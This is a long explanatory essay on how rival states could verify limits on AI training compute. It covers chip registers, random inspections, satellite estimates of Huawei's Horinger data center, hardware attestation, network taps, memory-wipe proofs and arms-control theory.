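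Nobody keeps a complete register of advanced AI chips today. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think further work could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. 3% of those would be enough for the 96-day run.

### How many chips does an inspector need to check?

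Suppose the developer's 30,000 chips are 3% of a registered fleet of one million, and an inspector reads the records of 100 chips picked at random. Each chip has a 97% chance of not having been used in the run. The chance that none of the 100 was used is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was.

The number of chips the inspector must check depends on the run's share of the fleet. If the fleet had 10 million chips, the same run would use 0.3% of them, and the inspector would have to check about 1,000. The developer could also lower its share by using 3,000 chips for 965 days. But if the inspector took a new sample of 100 every 96 days, the developer would have to escape detection in ten samples, and its chance of getting caught would still be 95%.

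This assumes honest records and a complete register. The chance of detection falls to 78% if the developer can convincingly forge the records of half its 30,000 chips, or if it replaces half of them with unregistered chips. The inspector could make up for either by checking about 200 chips instead of 100. But if the developer convincingly forges every record, or uses only unregistered chips, checking more chips won't help.

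Even an accurate record from one chip may not be enough, because in a run on 30,000 chips each chip does only a tiny share of the work. The record also has to show which run that work belonged to.

### How to catch a Chinchilla

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to link a single chip to a whole training run. Much of the later work on compute accounting builds on his paper, which he named after a language model from DeepMind. He assumed that a developer would break the rules only if it could still appear to follow them. He also wanted developers to be able to keep their data and models secret. His scheme works as follows:

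1. Governments monitor chip production and keep a directory of who owns each chip.
2. At random moments, built-in software pauses each chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the software records a hash of it, so the owner cannot change the copy later without being found out.
3. The owner keeps a "training transcript" for each model, with the training data, the settings and saved versions of the model from along the way.
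4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They check the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. For each hash, the owner has to produce the transcript of the run that led to that copy. The two sides test the transcript by repeating parts of the training on computers that both trust.
6. If the transcript is genuine, it shows how much compute the whole run used and whether it broke any other rule, such as a ban on certain training data.

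The copies have to be taken at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just beforehand. A copy from early in a run also proves little, since the owner might have stopped there. Shavit's method therefore guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the size that inspectors are looking for. To enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have to look for runs of half that size.

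Suppose a run takes *N* of the world's *C* chips for *T* days, and each chip makes an average of *f* copies a day. The chance that a randomly picked chip both took part and holds a copy is

*q* = (*N*/*C*)(1 − e^(−*fT*)).

To catch the run with probability *p*, inspectors need to check ln(1 − *p*)/ln(1 − *q*) chips.

Shavit assumes that chips copy their memory once every ten days on average, so 95% of them hold at least one copy after a 30-day run. He also assumes that each chip runs at its full speed of 10^15 operations a second. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would then take about 49,000 chips for 30 days. If the world had 10 million chips, inspectors would have to check about 500 a month to have a 90% chance of catching it. Smaller runs need far more inspections:

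| Size of run | Checks a year, 100,000 chips | Checks a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could look for runs of about 10^25 FLOP worldwide. He assumed there would be 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. There are now about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, so twice as many inspectors would be needed if the chips were that fast. That would still be a small effort for governments that took the danger seriously.

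The technical gaps are harder to close. Other researchers had fooled earlier methods of checking training records, and Shavit left the design of a secure method as an open problem. Many chips already sold lacked the security features that his scheme needs. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and he knew of no simple way to distinguish that work from training. Until someone finds a way, owners would have to leave some chips out of the scheme. Leaving out 3% of the fleet of one million would be enough to hide the 96-day run.

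### What is ready and what needs research

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart sort the available methods by what an agreement is meant to achieve. They wrote it in November 2024 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone. MIRI wants an international agreement, so it has a reason to hope that verification is feasible. But Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they discuss need years of research. They consider three goals:

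| Goal | Possible with existing technology | Needs more development |
|---|---|---|
| Find the AI chips | Registers, inspectors who count chips, cameras and guarded exits at data centers | Chips that securely report their own location (2–4 years) |
| Show that known chips are not doing a large training run | Slow connections between small groups of chips | Computers that both sides trust for repeating work; a secure monitor attached to each chip (up to 2 years to design and test) |
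| Show that a model's test results are genuine | Basic secure computing on current chips | Chips that can withstand attacks by states; better tests |

For the first goal, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centers. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and few house AI chips. Chips that report their own location would spare companies some inspections, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its reports. MIRI's *Summary*, from March 2026, still warns that chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

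To meet the second goal, a data center's owner would have to show that too little unexplained chip-time remains for a forbidden run. A fleet of one million chips provides 365 million chip-days a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs only 2.9 million. The owner would therefore have to account for more than 99% of the year's chip-time.

Slow connections between groups of chips could make it easier to check that they aren't being used to train a large model. Chips exchange huge amounts of data while training a large model together, but a group that only answers users' questions mainly sends out text. An agreement could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves and only slowly with everything else. Inspectors could check the wiring in person and with cameras, without seeing any code. Slow connections could also hinder permitted work, such as producing video.

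Scher and Thiergart want verification to make violations much harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. By that standard, the 96-day run would have to take at least 26 years. Weaker measures could still help when combined, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could often make up for missing technology, as with safety cases.

### What outsiders can measure without permission

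Huawei owns a large AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power for Epoch AI without going inside. They bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on the roofs. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so a building's cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power its computers can draw.

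The site has three zones with nearly identical buildings. Cottier and Bye ruled out one zone because it had too little cooling for a large number of AI chips. In the other two, they found four finished buildings that could supply their computers with 286 megawatts. They looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for colored smears left in the images by turning fans. They concluded that three of the buildings were running, with a capacity of 170 megawatts (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*).

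Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each one opened. They estimated that there were 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are about as powerful as 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

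If each H100-equivalent delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days (confidence interval 21 to 80 days). A rival can therefore be fairly sure, without China's permission, that the site could break a 10^26 limit within three months. The rival cannot tell from the roof whether this has happened, because chips give off heat both when training a forbidden model and when answering customers' questions.

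At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 would need about two and a half days for the same run. The capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Monthly inspections might discover a run at such a site only weeks after it had finished, which is too late to deter cheating when the prize for winning is large enough.

Outsiders also have to find a site before they can measure it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every data center above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.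 But a site with 10,000 chips could complete the 10^26 run in about 290 days, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to hide one several times that size.

Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. The IAEA's early system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors more power to investigate suspicious sites, and Baker found no known major failures of the stronger system. Inspectors who track compute would probably need similar powers, because they cannot find a secret data center by counting declared chips.

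### Does training compute still measure what matters?

Rivals who limit training compute do so because they worry about what the trained model can do. The most capable models have generally taken the most compute to train, but this correlation is weakening.

A fixed limit on training compute would let developers train steadily more capable models without breaking it, partly because algorithms improve. Rahman cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given quality falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years.

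Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improve, but a lower limit is harder to enforce. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 3,000 chips for 96 days, so an inspector would have to check about 1,000 of the million registered chips instead of 100. The developer could also fit the run into a site too small for satellites to recognize. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit falls, the search for hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail first.

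Shavit replied that the most worrying runs may be those at the frontier, which will probably continue to need enormous amounts of compute. This is a good answer if an agreement is meant to give society time to adjust to each new ability. It is weaker if rivals fear a particular ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, because training a model to have that ability takes less compute every year.

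Developers can also improve a model after its main training run by training it further on particular skills or letting it do more computation before it answers. A limit on the main run would not cover this later work. Scher and Thiergart expected much of the danger to come from it, and doubted that the size of the main run would remain a sufficient guide to that danger.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, therefore sets a separate, lower limit for further training. It also requires continuous checks on how declared data centers use their chips. The table compares its limits with those in two existing laws, using the same chip speed as before.

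| Compute | Rule | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports above this level | 7.9 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations above this level | 289 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | The draft treaty bans larger main training runs | 29 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | The draft treaty bans further training above this level | 3 days |
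| 10^22 FLOP | The draft treaty requires monitoring of training above this level | 7 hours |

Random sampling would be a poor way to enforce the lowest limits. Further training with 10^23 FLOP would occupy only 30 chips for 96 days, and an inspector would have to check about 100,000 of the million registered chips to have a 95% chance of finding one of those 30. The treaty would therefore need continuous monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe a proposal that sets no numerical limit on further training but requires developers to have a license for any change that makes a model more capable.

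A third objection is that developers may no longer need to put all their chips in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several distant data centers from volunteers who train a model together over the internet.

Linking large data centers would do little to hide a training run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a dozen sites could share a 10-gigawatt run, but each site would be far bigger than Horinger. Volunteers training a model together over the internet would be harder to track. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that such projects were growing about twentyfold a year but were unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade.

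A state or company that wanted to cheat would be a more serious problem because it might accept costs that an ordinary developer would avoid. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, found that a well-funded developer could exceed the main training limits in the table by spreading a run over many small sites, though this would cost much more.

Rahman's main answer to spread-out runs is a chip register. These runs waste some computing power, so they need more chips in total. A register that covers most of the world's chips would make the extra chips hard to obtain unnoticed. Sampling from the register also lets inspectors reach chips in any building. The draft treaty would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman would add a limit based on the cluster's memory, because small clusters with a lot of memory are especially useful for spread-out runs. Rahman would also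 support the register with surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

A register that began now would miss many of the chips already sold. Shavit expected old chips to matter less as new ones became faster, and this is true of a race to build the most capable model. But better algorithms would let the owner of a hidden stock of old chips train a more capable model each year without buying more chips.

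## What can the hardware itself prove to a rival?

A rival with a complete chip register could know that a building holds a thousand AI chips, but not whether the owner is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. The owner's logs would show which if the rival could trust them, but the owner can edit them, and a state can order a company to do so.

Researchers are designing equipment that produces evidence its owner cannot secretly change. Much of this equipment relies on hashes, short codes that let a rival detect any later change to a record without seeing the record itself. A hash does not show that the original record was true, so the owner must not be able to control the device that makes the hash.

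A good test for this equipment is whether it can verify the claim "this cluster only serves an approved model and trains nothing." Serving a model, or inference, means running a finished model to answer requests. Two states might want to make this claim to each other if they paused training but still wanted to use their existing models.

### Asking the chip

The most direct method is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about what it is running. Many processors contain a secret key that their owner is not supposed to be able to read. When the chip starts, secure boot lets it load only approved system software. The verifier then sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes of its software and model. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old statement.

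A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing.

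A chip could sign a statement identifying each model it loads, but its owner might load an unapproved model and delete the statement about it. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a secure count of the statements it has signed, so that a missing one would leave a gap in the count.

All of this fails if the owner can extract the key or bypass secure boot. Baker and colleagues call the record of such features mixed at best. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. A state that owns the building has far more time and equipment than a student. Manufacturers can sometimes repair a chip's built-in software after a sale, but usually not its hardware.

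Secure enclosures make physical attacks harder. A tamper-evident enclosure shows damage if someone opens it, so an inspector who finds it intact has evidence that nobody has touched the server since the last inspection. A tamper-proof enclosure would have to withstand the attack or disable the chip, and engineers find that much harder to build.

Signed replies can also support a claim about location. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometers away and cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore. A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The test also fails if someone has copied the chip's key, because another device could then sign the reply.

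### Does the cluster serve only the approved model?

A verifier that does not trust the chips can watch the cables instead. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how this might work between two hostile states with the best hackers in the world. The paper is a working draft from MIRI, and Cankaya published it partly so that experts would point out its mistakes. The system would check the first half of the claim as follows:

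1. Engineers divide the cluster into pods of a few hundred chips. Inspectors confirm that nothing can enter or leave a pod except through a monitored cable.
2. A customer's question arrives through the cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, computes hashes of everything it copies and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The prover receives the same hashes and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic. This confirms that the tap is sending nothing else.
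4. The prover keeps the traffic, along with a list of what each stretch of it was.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must feed the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers inside its own data center.
6. These computers check the traffic against the hashes. They then give the approved model the same question under the same settings and see whether the same answer comes out.
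7. If everything matches, the verifier learns only that those hashes passed.

If the prover cannot supply traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the traffic matches but the answer does not, the prover may have used another model or had a technical fault. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, since a prover that cheated could blame a fault.

Step 6 is recomputation, and sampling reduces the computing it requires. Suppose a cluster gives a million answers a day and 1,000 of them secretly come from an unapproved model. A verifier that recomputes 3,000 of the day's answers, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of finding at least one from that model while redoing only 0.3% of the work. If only ten answers a day came from the unapproved model, sampling 3,000 a day would take about 100 days to reach the same chance.

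An honest answer also has to be the same when the computation is repeated, and on AI chips it often isn't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A chip may add the same numbers in a different order each time because this is faster. Baker and colleagues identify six such obstacles to repeating a model's answers and a fairly simple remedy for each, such as using whole-number arithmetic and recording the random numbers the model used.

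Recomputation can also check declared training, as in Shavit's scheme. This check is harder to secure, because a developer could join records from different runs, and a random sample would probably miss the few places where the records meet. Baker and colleagues describe further checks, such as making the developer use training data in a random order it could not choose. They warn that researchers have done little testing of these defenses and may not have thought of every attack.

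Connections between individual chips are harder to tap because they can carry terabytes a second, and some are proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Even at 100 gigabytes a second, a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Cankaya would tap the cable that carries questions and answers, where there is much less data. Similar equipment already exists outside AI. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its network in Frankfurt.

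### Could it be training as well?

Recomputing the answers shows which model produced them, but the chips may also have done other work. A pod could serve the approved model with half its chips and train another model with the rest, without sending anything suspicious through the cable.

Small pods limit the size of practical training runs. At the chip speed assumed in the previous section, a pod of 256 chips would need 31 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. But it could do 10^23 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows for further training of an existing model, in about 11 days.

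The verifier could therefore require the prover to erase each pod's memory regularly, prove that it had erased everything, and reload only the approved model. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo Design, explains one way to prove the erasure. The machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the verifier chooses. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows very little time for each answer. Each number depends on many others, so a machine that has not stored it cannot recalculate it before the deadline. If the prover had kept 1% of the memory for a secret model, 300 random questions would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

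With daily erasure, the prover could use the 256-chip pod to put at most about 9 × 10^21 FLOP into a secret model before losing it, just below the level at which monitoring of training starts under the draft treaty. To continue the next day, the prover would have to send the partly trained model out through the tapped cable and then explain that traffic.

Amodo Design estimates that erasing one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes if it had no disks. If all the trays in a pod could do this at once, daily erasure would take up 3% of the pod's time. With disks, erasure would take about 24 hours, so even doing it weekly would take up a seventh of the time. The prover would probably have to keep the disks outside the pod. It would also have to erase the whole pod at once, because otherwise it could move the secret model from one tray to another.

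Power monitoring is a separate check on hidden training. Sensors show how many hours the chips were active, and the verifier compares this with the time the declared work should have taken. Suppose 1,000 chips run for a day, or 24,000 chip-hours, and the prover declares 3 × 10^22 operations. If each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and works at 40% efficiency, the declared work should take about 20,800 chip-hours, which leaves 13% of the total unexplained. But if the prover has secretly reached 50% efficiency, the declared work took only about 16,700 chip-hours, and 31% of the total was available for hidden training.

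Efficiency is hard to estimate because, as Baker and colleagues report, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. Power monitoring is therefore better at detecting a cluster that trains at full speed than one that does a little training alongside other work.

### Six layers of verification

Each of these devices has gaps, so Baker and colleagues propose combining them with methods that rely on people. They describe six layers of verification, each of which should be able to confirm compliance on its own if fully implemented.

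| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness | Cost and preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips that honestly record their own work | Owners, designers or manufacturers may defeat them | Slow and expensive if insecure chips need replacing |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange | Nobody has fully worked out how to deduce the work from the data | Some can go on existing chips; the strongest need redesigned connections |
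| Power and other sensors, with recomputation | Physical measurements and repeated samples | Imprecise, so small violations can hide | Up to one sensor per chip, or one per rack with larger errors |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees who report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal | Fairly simple, and ready soonest |
| Interviews with staff | The difficulty of lying consistently | Some people lie well | Fairly simple, with precedents |
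| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Already exists, and needs no cooperation |

The paper gives few figures for cost or preparation time. The largest, $120 billion, is an illustrative cost for replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each. The paper predicts that the chip, tap and sensor layers will remain open to evasion until research progresses substantially. Funders had spent little on that research when the paper was written. It mentions $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and another $2–10 million expected for related hardware in 2025.

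Layers are most useful together if they fail for different reasons. If each of the six independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a cheat would escape all six about 1.6% of the time. If one trick defeated both the taps and the sensors, that chance would at least double. Baker and colleagues separate the layers partly for this reason. A flaw in Nvidia's chips, for example, would not affect a power meter from another supplier or an engineer willing to report a violation.

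A layer also has to cover every way of cheating. The prover could lie about its declared work, declare work that breaks the rules, use known chips for undeclared work, or hide a whole data center. If a layer would catch the first three 90% of the time but the last only 20%, a prover that wanted to cheat would build a hidden data center. The taps and erasure in the test claim have this limitation because they prove nothing about chips the verifier does not know about.

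The human layers also make the technical ones harder to defeat, because sabotaging a device or forging its output takes people. If a violation needs 200 accomplices and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 accomplices, the chance falls to 18%. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, but Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink these numbers. If it does, verifiers may come to depend more on the devices.

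### Whose chip can both sides trust?

A monitoring device can provoke a rival's suspicion, as the dispute over Nvidia's chips shows. In May 2025, the American senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which aimed to stop smuggling to China by requiring exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a way to verify their location. In July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, but published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

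Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them. In December 2025 it announced optional software that customers could install to monitor their chips, including their location. This might satisfy a company that wants to track its own chips, but it would do little to help a government find smuggled ones, because smugglers can decline to install it.

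China's fear was reasonable even if the H20 contained nothing hidden. An American company designed the chip, American politicians wanted to add a tracker to it, and a Chinese buyer had no good way to confirm what was inside. The United States now has the same problem with Chinese chips. The data center at Horinger probably runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, so an American location check would not cover it. If those chips signed a statement that they were not being used for training, the United States would have to trust Huawei's keys.

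One response is to build a device that both sides can inspect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposes a family of such devices called FlexHEGs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small second processor that watches every instruction and data transfer. The second processor could prove what the chip had done without revealing the data, and could stop the chip from exceeding an agreed limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both new chips with these features and ways to retrofit existing ones.

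For the test claim, a working FlexHEG would be better than taps and power meters, because it would observe the computation itself and could block training before it started. Blocking is useful when the prize for winning is so large that a late warning is useless. But a rival would fear this feature most, because anyone who gained control of the second processors could shut down a country's data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a milder arrangement in which the prover's own chips issue the permits to run, and the verifier can see every permit but cannot refuse one.

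Both sides would still have to believe that the device is what it appears to be. They could publish the design, watch the factory and take apart a random sample, but this works only if the inspectors can recognize an altered device, which Cankaya doubts. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are almost undetectable even with an electron microscope. For three decades, arms control researchers tried to build electronics that nuclear rivals could both trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

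Cankaya would have each side use its own computers instead. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each supply a machine from a different supply chain to the isolated group that repeats the work. All three machines would receive the same data, and no verdict would leave the group unless they agreed. The two sides would need to inspect only simple parts that do no computing, such as the glass splitters that copy a light signal to several machines.

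If an American verifier uses an Nvidia chip to repeat work done on a Huawei chip, small differences in rounding may spoil the comparison. If it uses a Huawei chip, it relies on the prover's technology to check whether the prover is lying. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya recalls a way to use both, with an isolated copy of the prover's system for an exact comparison and the verifier's own device for an approximate one. The later system overview adds that the machine repeating the work should receive the question without the prover's answer, so that a sabotaged machine cannot simply copy it.

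Separate devices look like the better choice for an agreement that has to start soon, because engineers can add them to existing chips and neither side has to trust the other's silicon. Cankaya wants them to cost less than 10% as much as the chips they monitor and to take weeks or months to install, but nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet these goals. Jointly built devices could be more precise, but rivals would need years to design them and convince each other that the devices were safe.

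### What engineers have built so far

Two organizations were building test systems in 2026. The only available accounts are their own, and both have an interest in presenting the technology as promising.

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot is the closest thing yet to a working version of Cankaya's system. Amodo has not published results, so it is unclear how often it would catch a false claim or accuse an honest operator.

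Amodo first tested its memory-erasure method on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, and erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory, along with an attached disk. It then measured how fast H200 hardware could fill its memory and scaled up the results to get the 43-minute figure for a GB200 tray. The 24-hour figure comes from a test of a single one-terabyte disk, which took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. Amodo had to correct the first published version of these results because its calculation had left out part of the security requirement.

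The security margin in the test was small. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond for each answer. The processor it tested would need about 1.6 milliseconds to recalculate a missing number, so someone could cheat with a hidden processor twice as fast. Amodo expects that real data centers could use a much shorter deadline, which would widen the margin. It has not yet tried the method on a whole cluster, where network switches and other equipment also have memory.

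Lucid Computing, a startup, is concentrating on attacks. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to install monitoring equipment on two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute. The equipment is supposed to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. It compares attestation, power readings and data from a network traffic monitor with a signed description of each job.

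The institute will choose how to attack the system, and Lucid will not see the test plan in advance. The two have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. Lucid's targets include estimating the chips' computation from their power use to within 10%, and detecting any unauthorized change of location. A 10% error would be small enough to catch a cluster that was secretly training all day, but not one that spent a twentieth of its time on secret training.

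Amodo says that Lucid is already operating the testbed, but Lucid's own post describes an 18-month project that is just starting. Neither reports any test results. Lucid also offers researchers space in a data center in Sunnyvale, California, where it has installed one cabinet, but Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* does not guarantee that the cabinet will contain any AI chips.

Lucid acknowledges that the European testbed is not good enough for a treaty, that nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that it cannot detect computing the owner has not declared. It also cites Amodo's review of the field, which found that the basic algorithms had made significant progress but that work on installing taps reliably and securing the computers that repeat the computations was behind schedule. Nobody had yet begun to test recomputation against a determined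 attacker.

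## What else does a rival learn from the check?

A network tap that sends a verifier only hashes still shows when the cluster was busy. If the hashes stop for three days, the verifier might guess that the equipment failed or that the developer needed its chips for something else. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar problem at shared research facilities, where the timing and power use of computing jobs can reveal a team's research strategy even if nobody else can read its data.

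A rival that worries about such leaks may refuse a check it would have passed. This has happened repeatedly in arms control.

### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

Arms races are expensive, and two states that both arm may end up no safer than if neither had. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that such states seldom agree to stop because inspectors checking for compliance would also learn things that help an enemy. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

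In the model, one state might arm and another monitors it. In each period, the monitoring state either offers to settle their disputes or chooses a costly response, such as war or its own arms buildup. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest secretly in weapons. If the investment succeeds, the arming state can demand a better settlement. Inspectors raise the chance of detecting the investment, but what they see may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war.

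A deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the chance of detecting a violation is high enough to make the arming state comply. The security requirement is that inspections reveal so little that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

A simplified example shows how these can conflict. Suppose the arming state gains 4 if it cheats undetected and loses 6 if inspectors catch it. It will comply if the chance of detection is at least 40%. Each site it opens adds 10 percentage points to that chance, so it has to open at least four. But each open site also makes a war worth 1 more to the monitoring state, which values the deal at 5 more than a war fought without inside information. If more than five sites were open, the monitoring state would do better to attack. So the two states can agree on four or five sites. If each site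 exposed information worth 2 instead of 1, the monitoring state would attack once three were open, and no deal would work.

Without such leaks, a deal is always possible in Coe and Vaynman's model, even if cheating would quickly bring a decisive advantage. The monitoring state can offer the other side at least as much as that side could expect to gain by arming, and both save the cost of an arms race. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a large enough prize made cheating worthwhile despite a fast check, partly because neither company could pay the other to hold back. AI companies may find such payments hard to arrange, so removing the leaks might not be enough for them to reach a deal.

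### Palaces, empty cupboards and a missile factory

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear for the survival of Saddam Hussein and his regime. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, whose job had included concealing the weapons programs. That office also guarded Saddam, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, senior Iraqi officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

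American leaders took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman think that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their claim about inspections is better supported than their claim about the war, because the American government was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might not have been satisfied with a clean report.

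Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how weak it was. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers also feared that if inspections exposed this weakness, France would stop relying on Britain's promise to protect it from Germany. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections.

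Cold War negotiators found a way around this problem at least once. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site at any time, then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. In a second round of talks, it proposed access to a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders decided that their military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence. The result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, although its inspections could still miss some violations.

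Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The figure doesn't measure how much of that arming better inspection methods could have prevented.

### Where AI falls

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why by rating each technology on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology that is hard to distinguish, and they see more unrelated secrets if it is highly integrated.

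| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since the 1970s | Agreements with restricted inspections: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish | Agreements with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies. For almost every technology in the dead zone, states failed to reach an agreement. Only two cases fall in the most favorable cell, so the evidence there is limited.

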